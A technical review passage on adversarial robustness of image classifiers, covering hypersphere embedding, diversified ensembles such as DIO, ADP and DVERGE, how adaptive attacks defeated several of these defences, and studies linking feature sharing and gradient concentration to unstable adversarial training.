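### Separation inside adversarial training

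Unlike the separation losses alone, adversarial training uses images with perturbations chosen to move the features. Under AutoAttack, the MMC network had 43.48% accuracy with adversarial training and 0% without it. This doesn't show that the MMC loss helped. In the same evaluation, a ResNet-18 with fast adversarial training and no separation loss had 43.21%, and the larger network in the table had 44.04%. The right comparison would be an adversarially trained ResNet-32 with ordinary cross-entropy, which Croce and Hein's list doesn't include.

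Pang and colleagues did make that comparison, but with PGD-50. When the training attack aimed at a chosen wrong class, the MMC loss raised accuracy at 8/255 from 47.8% to 53.5%. When the training attack tried to cause any error, accuracy rose only from 53.9% to 55.0%. There is also reason to doubt the larger gain, because doubling the limit to 16/255 lowered that MMC network's accuracy only to 45.1%, while the cross-entropy network's fell to 16.0%.

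Hypersphere embedding separates classes by angle rather than by distance. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, scale the penultimate features to length 1 and do the same with each class's weight vector in the classification head. They also remove the head's offsets. The score of class $l$ is then $\cos\theta_l$, the cosine of the angle between the features and that class's weights. During training, they subtract a margin $m$ from the correct class's cosine:

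$$-\log\frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{l\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_l}}$$

Here $s$ is a constant that scales the cosines. For example, if $m$ is 0.2 and an image has a cosine of 0.5 with its own class and 0.4 with another, the prediction is correct. But the loss treats the 0.5 as 0.3, so training keeps pushing the image towards its own class. The margin widens the angles between classes without requiring all features of a class to reach the same point.

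Pang and colleagues give several reasons why this should suit adversarial training:

- Without offsets, the length of the feature vector can't change the predicted class. Normalising it stops the training attack from wasting part of each step on changing the length.
- The network can no longer lower its loss by lengthening the features of images that it already classifies well, so it has to concentrate on harder ones, which are mostly the attacked images.
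- Equal weight lengths stop a class that appears often among the attack's wrong answers from gaining an advantage through longer weights.

They added hypersphere embedding to three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.031. The three were PGD training, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which penalises differences between the class scores of clean and attacked images. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent without and then with hypersphere embedding. The feature attack targets the hidden features.

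| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-500 | Feature attack | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.75 → 86.19 | 53.97 → 59.36 | 51.63 → 57.59 | 52.38 → 52.88 | 51.23 → 54.45 |
| ALP | 87.18 → 89.91 | 52.29 → 57.69 | 50.13 → 51.78 | 49.55 → 48.64 | 50.54 → 51.86 |
| TRADES | 84.62 → 84.88 | 56.48 → 62.02 | 54.84 → 60.75 | 55.09 → 58.13 | 53.58 → 53.50 |

Under PGD-20, all three networks gained more than 5 points. The gain nearly disappears under the fairer measure, which is each network's result against its most damaging attack. PGD training improved from 51.23% to 52.88%, ALP fell from 49.55% to 48.64%, and TRADES barely changed, from 53.58% to 53.50%. AutoAttack includes FAB, so the TRADES network trained with the method should score no higher than about 53.5% under AutoAttack. Its 62.02% under PGD-20 therefore overstates its robustness by at least 8 points.

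The small range of the cosines may explain why PGD does so badly here. In the paper's formula for the attack, the scores are the cosines without the factor $s$, so they all lie between −1 and 1. With ten classes, the probability of the correct class can never exceed 45%, and the gradient gives one wrong class at most 7.4 times the weight it gives another. The attack therefore moves towards a blend of all nine wrong classes instead of the one that is easiest to reach. This would be the opposite of the problem with the MMC loss, where the scores are too far apart for cross-entropy to be useful to an attacker.

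Hypersphere embedding adds almost no computation. With a fast form of adversarial training, 30 epochs took 11.48 minutes instead of 11.38. Accuracy under PGD-50 rose from 46.40% to 52.55%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.80% to 82.58%. A follow-up paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023), argues that existing forms of adversarial training don't make full use of the angles and proposes two further penalties that do. Any gain from such penalties needs testing with attacks other than PGD on cross-entropy, because changing the scale or geometry of the scores can weaken that attack without making the network more robust.

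## Does diversity between networks or branches work better than diversity within one network?

Training several networks to use different features makes adversarial examples transfer less between them, but has given little reliable protection against an attacker who targets all the networks at once. The experiments compare diversified ensembles with ordinary ensembles or with one smaller network. None includes a single diversified network with as many parameters as the ensemble, so they can't show that diversity between networks works better than diversity within one.

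An ensemble usually averages the predictions of its members, so it may still be right when a perturbation fools only one of them. Members trained in the ordinary way don't differ enough for this to work.

### Why the same example fools different networks

In *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wiedeman and Wang (2021) trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST, with an extra term that kept the two networks' weights a chosen distance apart. The distance had no effect on how often adversarial examples transferred. They also found that a linear map could predict one network's features in a late hidden layer from the other's almost perfectly, on both clean and attacked images, so the two layers carried nearly the same information even though their individual units differed.

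This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's theory that separately trained networks acquire similar weaknesses. It also fits the main idea of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that networks learn patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can change. Two networks trained on the same images will learn many of the same patterns.

To make the networks differ, Wiedeman and Wang penalise the linear relationship between their features. For a batch of images, linear regression predicts the features of the second network from those of the first. The correlation loss is

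$$\mathcal{L}_R = \log(SS_{\text{total}} + \varepsilon) - \log(SS_{\text{res}} + \varepsilon)$$

where $SS_{\text{total}}$ is the total squared variation of the second network's features around their mean, $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the part that the regression leaves unexplained, and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ keeps the logarithms stable. Apart from $\varepsilon$, the loss equals $-\log(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the regression explains. It is 4.6 for an $R^2$ of 0.99 and 0.9 for an $R^2$ of 0.6. Unlike DeCov, it doesn't compare units of the same network, so each network could still contain many duplicates.

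With the loss, the $R^2$ between the first principal components of the two networks fell from 0.991 to 0.605. Adversarial examples transferred considerably less often under both FGSM and PGD, although the difference shrank as the perturbations grew. Average clean accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.4% for convolutional networks and fell from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected ones.

A low correlation doesn't prove that two networks use different features to make predictions. Suppose the second network has two features with equal variance, one shared with the first network and one unrelated to anything in it. $R^2$ is then 0.5, even if the second network's head gives no weight to the unrelated feature. The measured fall in transfer is therefore better evidence that the networks predict differently than the fall in correlation is.

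### Two branches with shared layers

Wiedeman and Wang also built an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, with two separate bottlenecks between a shared encoder and a shared decoder. The correlation loss keeps the two compressed versions different, and a classifier labels both reconstructions. When they attacked both branches at once with FGSM and 40-step PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two-branch network protected more images than an ordinary autoencoder did.

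However, they counted an image as correct if the classifier labelled either reconstruction correctly. The ordinary autoencoder produced only one reconstruction per image, and a user who didn't know the right answer couldn't tell which of the two reconstructions to trust. The accuracy of the individual branches is a fairer measure, and it was similar to the ordinary autoencoder's and somewhat higher under the larger perturbations. The experiment didn't include a two-branch network without the correlation loss, so it doesn't isolate the effect of decorrelation.

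The number of shared layers mattered more than the width or depth of the bottlenecks. On MNIST, where each path had six layers, accuracy under attack improved as the number of unshared layers rose from two to four to six. Sharing layers saves computation, but a perturbation that disturbs a shared layer reaches both branches.

The loss also needs large batches, because a regression with many features explains some variation by chance. For CIFAR-10, Wiedeman and Wang used batches of 1,250 images for 448 features. With those numbers, the regression would explain about 36% of the variation even if the two sets of features were unrelated.

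### Orthogonal heads on one feature extractor

Diversity via orthogonality (DIO) shares almost everything. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Orthogonal Diversity*, keep one set of convolutional layers and attach $L$ classification heads to it, usually ten. Every head receives the same penultimate features $z$. At test time, the network picks one head at random for each prediction and doesn't average them. The training loss is

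$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(h^i(z), y) + \alpha\sum_{i\neq j}\langle W^i, W^j\rangle^2 + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_d$$

where $h^i$ is head $i$, $W^i$ is its weight matrix, and $\langle W^i, W^j\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The last term, $\mathcal{L}_d$, asks each correctly classified image to keep a minimum distance from the boundaries of every head. Fang and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.1.

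The orthogonality term is weak, as they acknowledge. A head with 512 features and ten classes has 5,120 weights, and two random vectors of that length are already nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.014. They add the distance term partly to compensate.

A more basic problem is that orthogonal heads can compute the same function. For example, with one feature $z$ and two classes, a head with weights 2 and 0 is orthogonal to one with weights 0 and −2. But in both heads, the first class's logit minus the second's is $2z$, so they give identical probabilities for every image. Heads can also be orthogonal because they use different copies of the same feature.

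Fang and colleagues instead argue that the benefit comes from better shared layers, because features that must work for many different heads become more stable during training. If so, the heads don't need to disagree at test time.

The first experiments used only clean training images. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Perturbations are limited to 8/255 for FGSM and for the transferred examples, which Fang and colleagues made with FGSM on the ordinary network. The C&W attack searches for a small Euclidean perturbation, and Square has a Euclidean limit of 0.5.

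| Training | Clean | FGSM | C&W | Transferred | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.64 | 25.31 | 29.77 | 25.31 | 15.93 |
| Learned class centres | 83.66 | 30.06 | 40.93 | 30.89 | 24.58 |
| Random noise on the weights | 94.43 | 27.73 | 34.57 | 37.42 | 60.42 |
| DIO | 94.59 | 38.57 | 41.64 | 39.92 | 45.33 |

On CIFAR-100, DIO raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.41% to 19.13%, while clean accuracy fell slightly, from 74.94% to 74.17%. These results are weak evidence of robustness because FGSM takes only one step, the C&W attack ran for at most three iterations in each round of its search, and there is no PGD or AutoAttack result.

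The Square results are probably misleading too. Square tries random changes and keeps those that worsen the output. If different heads produce the outputs it compares, the difference partly reflects the switch between heads. The two defences with the highest accuracy under Square are also the two that are random at test time.

### DIO with adversarial training

Fang and colleagues then added DIO to five kinds of adversarial training. AWP perturbs the weights as well as the images. LBGAT uses a second network, trained on clean images, as a guide. GAIRAT gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. Each cell gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, first without DIO and then with it, for the best checkpoint. PGD-20 and AutoAttack use a perturbation limit of 8/255.

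| Adversarial training | Clean | PGD-20 | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.48 → 82.75 | 50.70 → 51.01 | 72.42 → 81.85 | 47.34 → 49.36 |
| TRADES | 82.10 → 82.61 | 52.85 → 52.87 | 71.05 → 81.53 | 49.29 → 50.50 |
| AWP | 80.28 → 79.51 | 53.35 → 53.30 | 69.93 → 78.78 | 48.69 → 50.53 |
| LBGAT | 83.23 → 82.08 | 51.08 → 51.28 | 72.83 → 80.22 | 48.06 → 48.99 |
| GAIRAT | 78.09 → 79.76 | 59.39 → 62.45 | 64.51 → 79.70 | 36.73 → 45.37 |

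For methods other than GAIRAT, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.0 points under AutoAttack but hardly changed under PGD-20. A real gain in robustness should usually appear under both. With GAIRAT, the Square attack lowered accuracy by only 0.06 points from its clean level, so the random heads seem to have disrupted that attack almost completely. AutoAttack includes a version of Square, and the network also changes between steps of its other attacks. Some of the gain under AutoAttack may therefore come from randomness.

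The results for the larger WideResNet-34-10 are more encouraging. With standard adversarial training, accuracy rose from 52.10% to 53.80% under PGD-20 and from 49.96% to 52.05% under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy fell only from 86.48% to 86.20%. With AWP, clean accuracy rose from 81.69% to 84.46% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.18% to 54.37%. With TRADES, accuracy under AutoAttack rose only 0.4 points, and accuracy under PGD-20 fell slightly.

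Fang and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks to check whether randomness explained the results. The first runs PGD on the average loss of all heads, which removes the randomness from the gradient. The second attacks each head separately. For a WideResNet with GAIRAT and 40 heads, average accuracy under the 20-step versions was 67.58% and 67.06%, about the same as under PGD with random heads. They concluded that DIO doesn't depend on gradient masking.

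These attacks weren't strong enough to support that conclusion, because AutoAttack had already reduced the same network's accuracy to about 50%. A better test would run AutoAttack on one fixed head, or on the average of all heads. The adaptive attacks do show that the heads have similar weaknesses, because an attack on all 40 heads together did almost as much damage to each head as an attack made for that head alone. If DIO improves robustness, it probably does so through the shared features rather than through disagreement between heads.

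The ablation doesn't show whether orthogonality matters either. When Fang and colleagues removed the orthogonality term, they also reduced the number of heads from ten to one. They didn't test ten heads without the term, and they tested the reduced versions only under FGSM.

### Ensembles that diversify hidden features

In *Adversarial Defence by Diversified Simultaneous Training of Deep Ensembles*, Huang, Ke and colleagues (2021) train three or five complete ResNet-18 networks together using two methods. The first is a form of dropout in a layer of 512 units near the output. It sorts the units of all networks into intervals by how strongly they respond, then assigns each network one of the most populated intervals. During training, a network keeps units in its own interval with probability 0.9 and other units with probability at most 0.1. The second method penalises the cosine similarity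 between each pair of networks' gradients with respect to the image.

The dropout separates units by how strongly they respond, not by what they respond to, so two networks could meet its criterion by learning the same feature at different scales. The paper's measure of feature diversity has the same weakness. It compares the average activation in each network, so it would rate a network as different if all its activations were larger.

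On CIFAR-100 with three networks, the full method lowered clean accuracy from 80.32% to 79.81%. Accuracy under ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.02 (about 5/255) rose from 2.88% to 29.88%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy under the same attack rose from 5.30% to 17.49%, but clean accuracy fell from 67.36% to 64.68%.

The direct FGSM attack seems to have missed some adversarial examples. With five networks on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 49.85% under direct FGSM at 0.02 but 45.62% on FGSM examples transferred from an ordinary ensemble with a different architecture. A direct attack should be stronger than a transferred one, and against the undefended ensemble it was much stronger. PGD didn't show this problem, although ten steps may be too few.

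Combining the dropout with adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100 from 44.11% to 51.02% at 0.02, and from 15.69% to 26.13% at 0.04. Huang and colleagues don't report clean accuracy or AutoAttack results for these networks, so the size of the real gain is uncertain.

DVERGE diversifies weaknesses more directly. It searches for small image changes that exploit one network's fragile features and trains the other networks to classify the changed images correctly. The networks take turns, so each one learns to resist attacks that work on its partners. This resembles adversarial training, except that a network doesn't train on attacks against itself. Wiedeman and Wang found that attacks transferred less between pairs of MNIST networks trained with a simplified version of DVERGE if the networks had first trained with the correlation loss.

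Latent feature diversification also trains each network on the others' weaknesses. *LAFED* (2024) argues that ensembles lack diversity partly because their members train on batches that are too similar. For each network, the method extracts vulnerable features from the others and mixes them in a hidden layer, using random weights that change each round. The network then trains on these mixtures with softened labels. The paper reports less similar features and better robustness than earlier ensemble methods.

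### A comparison on heart recordings

Wiedeman and Wang (2022), in *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification*, compared several kinds of ensemble on recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They used a version of their decorrelation method that needs less computation, and another method that gives each network a different band of frequencies from the input. The table gives accuracy in per cent on a data set with four classes. The attack strengths are measured on the scale of the recordings, so they aren't comparable with limits on pixel changes.

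| Ensemble | Clean | PGD, strength 10 | PGD, strength 50 | PGD, strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.82 | 72.45 | 10.90 | 4.10 |
| Decorrelated features | 84.41 | 72.57 | 26.61 | 9.50 |
| Separate frequency bands | 86.75 | 70.46 | 32.12 | 19.81 |
| Both | 85.58 | 73.86 | 54.51 | 36.34 |
| Adversarial training | 83.35 | 79.72 | 58.15 | 15.01 |
| DVERGE | 83.59 | 69.52 | 10.67 | 2.81 |

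Decorrelation helped, and helped much more when the networks also received different frequencies. Forcing networks to use different parts of the input may be more effective than training them to process the same input differently. DVERGE did no better than ordinary training on this data set, although it moderately improved robustness on a second one.

The attack targeted only the first network in each ensemble, so the table measures how well perturbations transfer from that network to the rest. An attacker with access to the whole ensemble could do better, and the diversified ensembles might lose their advantage.

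### Diverse predictions and the failure of ADP

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) acts on predictions instead of hidden features. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, want all members to agree on the correct class but to differ in how they distribute the remaining probability. They remove the correct class from each network's predictions, scale the rest to length 1 and collect these lists as the columns of a matrix $M$. The diversity is

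$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(M^\top M)$$

$\mathrm{ED}$ is 1 if the lists are perpendicular and 0 if two of them are the same. Training minimises the sum of the networks' cross-entropy losses minus $(\alpha\,\mathcal{H} + \beta\log\mathrm{ED})$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Without the entropy term, the best solution is for every network to give the correct class a probability of 1, which leaves no probability for them to distribute differently among the other classes.

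With three networks, ten classes and the paper's settings, the best probability for the correct class is, in theory, about 0.59. For a picture of a dog, each network would then give about 0.14 to each of three wrong classes. These might be car, frog and ship for one network and plane, truck and cat for another.

The ensemble's clean error on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each member became slightly worse on its own. Accuracy under ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.01 rose from 23.4% to 48.4%. Most of this apparent gain came from the entropy term, which alone raised accuracy to 43.2%.

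Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the attacks had probably stopped too early. One sign was that ADP without adversarial training had seemed more robust than an adversarially trained ensemble under one attack. They used the released networks and kept the same perturbation limit, less than a third of the usual 8/255.

| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original PGD with ten steps | 48.4 |
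| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7 |
| Adding an attack that moves along the decision boundary | 5 |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0 |

ADP therefore gave no robustness that survived, even against small perturbations. Its penalty controls which wrong classes each network prefers on clean images, but doesn't limit how quickly the scores change as the image changes. An attacker can therefore push all the networks towards an error even if they initially prefer different wrong classes.

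### Why diverse gradients also need smooth networks

Other methods diversify the gradients with respect to the image, since gradients determine the direction of most attacks. Yang and co-authors (2021) argued that diverse gradients reduce the transfer of attacks between networks only if the networks are also smooth. Their method, TRS, therefore promotes both orthogonal gradients and smoothness, according to the summary in *Learning from Peers* (2025).

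A short calculation shows why smoothness matters. Suppose an attacker moves an image a distance $r$ along the gradient of network 1, and the gradient of network 2 at the clean image is perpendicular to it. If the gradient of network 2 changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance, its loss can rise by at most

$$\frac{\kappa r^2}{2}$$

The largest $r$ that a limit of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10 is 1.74. At this $r$, if $\kappa = 0.1$, the loss of network 2 rises by at most 0.15, so the attack hardly transfers. If $\kappa = 2$, the bound is 3, and a rise that large would reduce the probability of the correct class from 99% to about 5%. The gradients are perpendicular in both cases, but in the second they may stop being perpendicular a short distance away.

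The ablation by Huang and colleagues is consistent with this argument. On CIFAR-100 at a perturbation limit of 0.02, the gradient penalty alone gave 2.45% accuracy under PGD, slightly less than the 2.88% of an ordinary ensemble. The dropout alone gave 22.43%, and adding the gradient penalty raised this to 29.88%. They didn't measure smoothness, though, so other explanations are possible.

### Attacking all the networks at once

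One example can fool two networks even when transfer between them is low. Suppose an image has two pixels, each with the value 0.5. Network 1 uses only the first pixel and network 2 only the second, and each network is correct as long as its pixel is positive. An attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.6. Lowering the first pixel by 0.6 fools network 1 but doesn't affect network 2, so transfer is zero. The attacker can also lower both pixels by 0.6, because the limit applies to each pixel separately, and this fools both networks. The ensemble is therefore no more robust than either member, even though its members use different pixels.

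Diversity helps more when the limit is on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. As with the perpendicular gradients in a Bayesian network, attacking $K$ equally sensitive networks at once takes a perturbation $\sqrt{K}$ times as long as attacking one, which is about 1.7 times as long for three networks and 3.2 times as long for ten. The gain is modest for ordinarily trained networks, which can fail under very small perturbations.

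Tramèr and colleagues defeated two more ensembles by attacking each one as a whole. In the first, each member learned a different division of the classes into two groups, and the pattern of the members' answers identified the class. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% against perturbations of up to 0.031. Accuracy fell below 5% when Tramèr and colleagues removed numerically unstable steps from the gradient calculation and targeted each wrong class in turn.

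The second ensemble, EMPIR, used three networks that stored their weights and activations at different numerical precisions and took a majority vote. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, whereas the original evaluation had reported 13.5% at the much larger limit of 0.1.

An ensemble that resists transfer can still be useful against an attacker who can't see its weights or query it many times. Wiedeman and Wang suggest, for instance, that a developer could train a public network first and then train the deployed network to have features uncorrelated with the public one's. This would protect only against attackers whose networks resemble the public one.

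### Parameters and training time

An ensemble of $K$ complete networks has $K$ times as many parameters as one network and needs $K$ times as much computation per prediction. In DIO, nine extra heads on a ResNet-18 add about 46,000 parameters to a network of about 11 million, and each prediction uses only one head.

The diversity term itself can add very little training time or more than everything else combined:

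| Method | Training time without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, five networks | 204 seconds per epoch | 227 |
| ADP, 20 networks | 692 seconds per epoch | 744 |
| Diversified dropout, three networks | 54 seconds per epoch | 93 |
| Gradient penalty, three networks | 54 seconds per epoch | 703 |
| Decorrelation on heart recordings | about 355 minutes per network | about 365 |

Training with the gradient penalty is slow because it requires differentiating the gradient itself. DVERGE needs much more computation than a decorrelation penalty because it repeatedly searches for new changes to the images.

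The same resources could be used for a larger single network. With standard adversarial training and no diversity term, Fang and colleagues raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.34% to 49.96% by replacing the ResNet-18 with a WideResNet-34-10, which has about four times as many parameters. This gain was slightly larger than DIO's on the ResNet-18, although DIO needs far fewer parameters.

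## Does feature diversity make adversarial training more stable?

The evidence that diverse hidden features make adversarial training more stable is indirect. Two 2025 studies connect instability with a loss of variety, but one measures how much different classes share features, and the other measures how widely the gradient spreads over the pixels. Neither study adds a penalty that makes hidden features differ.

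### What counts as stable training

The natural measure of stability against robust overfitting, the late decline in robustness on test images, is the gap in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints. For catastrophic overfitting, the measure is whether accuracy under a multi-step attack collapses at any point during single-step training. A stable method should also give similar results across random seeds.

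These measures can mislead. A penalty can narrow the gap simply by making the best checkpoint worse, and a table of best checkpoints can hide a later collapse. Averages over seeds can also mislead. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* lists an average AutoAttack accuracy of 32.46% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, for ELLE, a method that tries to keep the loss nearly linear around each image. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give those figures, so the average may not have been close to the accuracy of any of the three networks.

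Three runs are also too few to rule out occasional collapse. If a method collapses in a third of runs, there is a 30% chance that three runs will all succeed. With ten runs, the chance is 2%.

### Features that several classes share

A feature that responds to wheels can help a network recognise both cars and trucks. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, call this a cross-class feature and argue that robust overfitting begins when the network stops using such features.

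Their measure starts from the classification head. The score of class $i$ is a sum over the penultimate features, in which each term is the feature's value times the head's weight for that class. The list of these terms shows how much each feature contributes to the score. Wei and colleagues average the list over attacked test images of class $i$ to get a vector $A_i$, and then compare the vectors of different classes:

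$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}, \qquad \mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i \neq j} \max(C_{ij}, 0)$$

CAS stands for class attribution similarity. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, so CAS can't exceed 90. Suppose the score for cars comes equally from wheels and a rounded roof, and the score for trucks equally from wheels and a cargo bed. The two classes then have a similarity of 0.5. If the wheels contribute only a tenth as much as the other features, the similarity drops to 0.01.

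Wei and colleagues trained a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD for 200 epochs. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. CAS rose until about the same time and then fell well below its early value. The table gives CAS and robust accuracy for three perturbation limits used in training.

| Training limit | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, last | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 (%) | Best (%) | Last (%) |
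|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

In the proposed explanation, a wheel feature raises the truck score as well as the car score on a picture of a car. Early in training this hardly matters, because the feature helps to rule out cats, birds and most other classes. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have. If an attacker then alters those features in a new image, the network has less other evidence for classifying it correctly.

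One intervention was to change the perturbation limit. At 2/255 there was little robust overfitting and no significant difference in CAS between the best and last checkpoints. Both effects grew as the limit rose to 8/255, then shrank at higher limits. As the table shows, the gap in robust accuracy between the two checkpoints fell from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 3.2 at 16/255. Wei and colleagues suggest that a network trained against very large perturbations learns fewer shared features and so has fewer to lose. The best checkpoint is also much less accurate at 16/255, so the smaller gap doesn't mean the network is better.

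The other intervention was knowledge distillation, in which a teacher network's predicted probabilities replace part of the usual target. The teacher may give a car a small probability of being a truck, so training pushes the student network less strongly to discard features the two classes share, such as wheels. With distillation, CAS was similar at the best and last checkpoints, and robust overfitting was milder.

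CAS also declined on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with a Euclidean perturbation limit, and in a small vision transformer. In single-step training, CAS fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting.

These results show only an imperfect correlation. At every limit in the table, the last checkpoint was more robust than the network at epoch 10, even though its CAS was much lower. The interventions also changed more than the use of shared features. A larger limit makes the whole task harder, and a teacher's probabilities can reduce memorisation in other ways. The fall to 2.1 may result from the collapse, because CAS uses attacked images, and a collapsed network misclassifies nearly all of them.

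### When training discards a useful feature

Wei and colleagues support their explanation with a model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. An active feature has a normally distributed value with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and an inactive one is 0. A linear classifier gives weight $w_1$ to the class-specific features and $w_2$ to the shared ones. Training minimises the expected amount by which the highest wrong score exceeds the correct score under attack, plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. The solution is

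$$w_1 = \frac{\mu - 2\epsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\mu - 2\epsilon - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\right)$$

The term $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$ makes the shared features less useful. It arises because each of the two wrong classes shares a feature with the correct class, and the stronger competitor is the one whose shared feature has the larger value on a given image.

With $\mu = \sigma = 1$, training discards the shared features once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.22, even though they would still be useful. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, a classifier with equal weights would score the correct class above a given wrong class on 71% of attacked images, compared with 66% for one that used only class-specific features. Softer labels raise the threshold, to 0.27 when a tenth of the loss rewards the scores of the wrong classes.

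The model shows that minimising a robust loss can discard features that would improve robust accuracy. But it assumes unlimited data, so accuracy is the same on training and test images and robust overfitting can't occur.

### Shared features, separated classes and decorrelated units

If features shared between classes protect against robust overfitting, losses that push classes apart could make it worse. A loss that places all class centres at equal distances discourages shared features such as wheels, much as the usual labels do late in training. Wei and colleagues didn't test a separation loss, but a simple test would compare the best and last checkpoints of adversarial training with and without one, such as the angular margin of hypersphere embedding.

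Decorrelation doesn't have this conflict. Suppose a network distinguishes cars, trucks, cats and horses with one feature for wheels and one for large size. Each feature is active for two classes, and their covariance is 0 if the four classes are equally common, so DeCov would not penalize them. Placing the four classes at equal distances from each other would take three directions instead of two. A network can therefore have a higher participation ratio while its classes share features less, which is another reason to distinguish the two kinds of diversity.

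### Concentrated gradients and catastrophic overfitting

For single-step training, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* proposes that collapse occurs when the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is concentrated in a few pixel values. This is a property of the input gradient $g$, not of the hidden features. The paper measures it with a variant of the participation ratio:

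$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1}{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, and $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the FGSM perturbation. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have gradients of equal size, $\mathrm{PR}_1$ is 3,072 and the angle is 0°. If 300 values have gradients of equal size and the rest have gradients near zero, $\mathrm{PR}_1$ is about 300 and the angle is about 72°. FGSM still changes every value by the maximum allowed amount, so most of the perturbation goes into values that barely affect the loss.

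The diversity of hidden features does not determine how concentrated the input gradient is. A single feature that sums all the pixels has a gradient spread over the whole image, although it provides only one direction of variation. In a network with 3,072 independent features, each computed from a different pixel value, the output gradient is nonzero for only one pixel value if the head uses only one feature.

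In a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, $\mathrm{PR}_1$ dropped sharply when the network collapsed. A second measure, the entropy gap, dropped too. If $\rho_i$ is the share of value $i$ in the sum of the absolute gradients, the entropy gap is

$$\Delta H = -\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \ln\rho_i + \sum_i \rho_i\ln\rho_i$$

The paper treats the fall in the gap as another sign of concentration, but the formula suggests otherwise. The gap is 0 for an evenly spread gradient and 3.3 for four values with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Both measures can fall together if the smallest gradients become less extreme while the largest ones dominate more, so concentration doesn't fully describe what happened. The paper's supplement calls the pattern preliminary and reports that both measures rose before they fell.

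### A modified single-step attack

The remedy is $l^p$-FGSM, which takes smaller steps where the gradient is small:

$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

Setting $q = 1$ gives ordinary FGSM, $q = 2$ gives a step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient, and values in between give intermediate steps. A pixel value whose gradient is a hundredth of another's moves 63% as far as the other when $q = 1.1$, and 1% as far when $q = 2$.

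A fixed $q$ didn't work well in the experiments. Values near 1 only delayed the collapse, while larger values stabilized training but made the networks less robust. The final method therefore uses $\mathrm{PR}_1$ and the entropy gap to choose a separate $q$ for each image, so that the angle to the gradient shrinks by a set fraction $\beta$, usually between 1% and 10%.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, both in per cent, for WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10, averaged over three seeds. RS-FGSM starts each attack from a random perturbation. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and doesn't clip the result.

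| Limit | FGSM | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | $l^p$-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81 / 74.72 | 90.64 / 71.47 | 89.27 / 73.14 | 89.02 / 76.14 |
| 4/255 | 87.86 / 61.58 | 86.58 / 54.85 | 86.34 / 59.81 | 85.71 / 62.12 |
| 8/255 | 84.89 / 0.00 | 80.14 / 35.77 | 74.73 / 41.65 | 79.81 / 42.43 |
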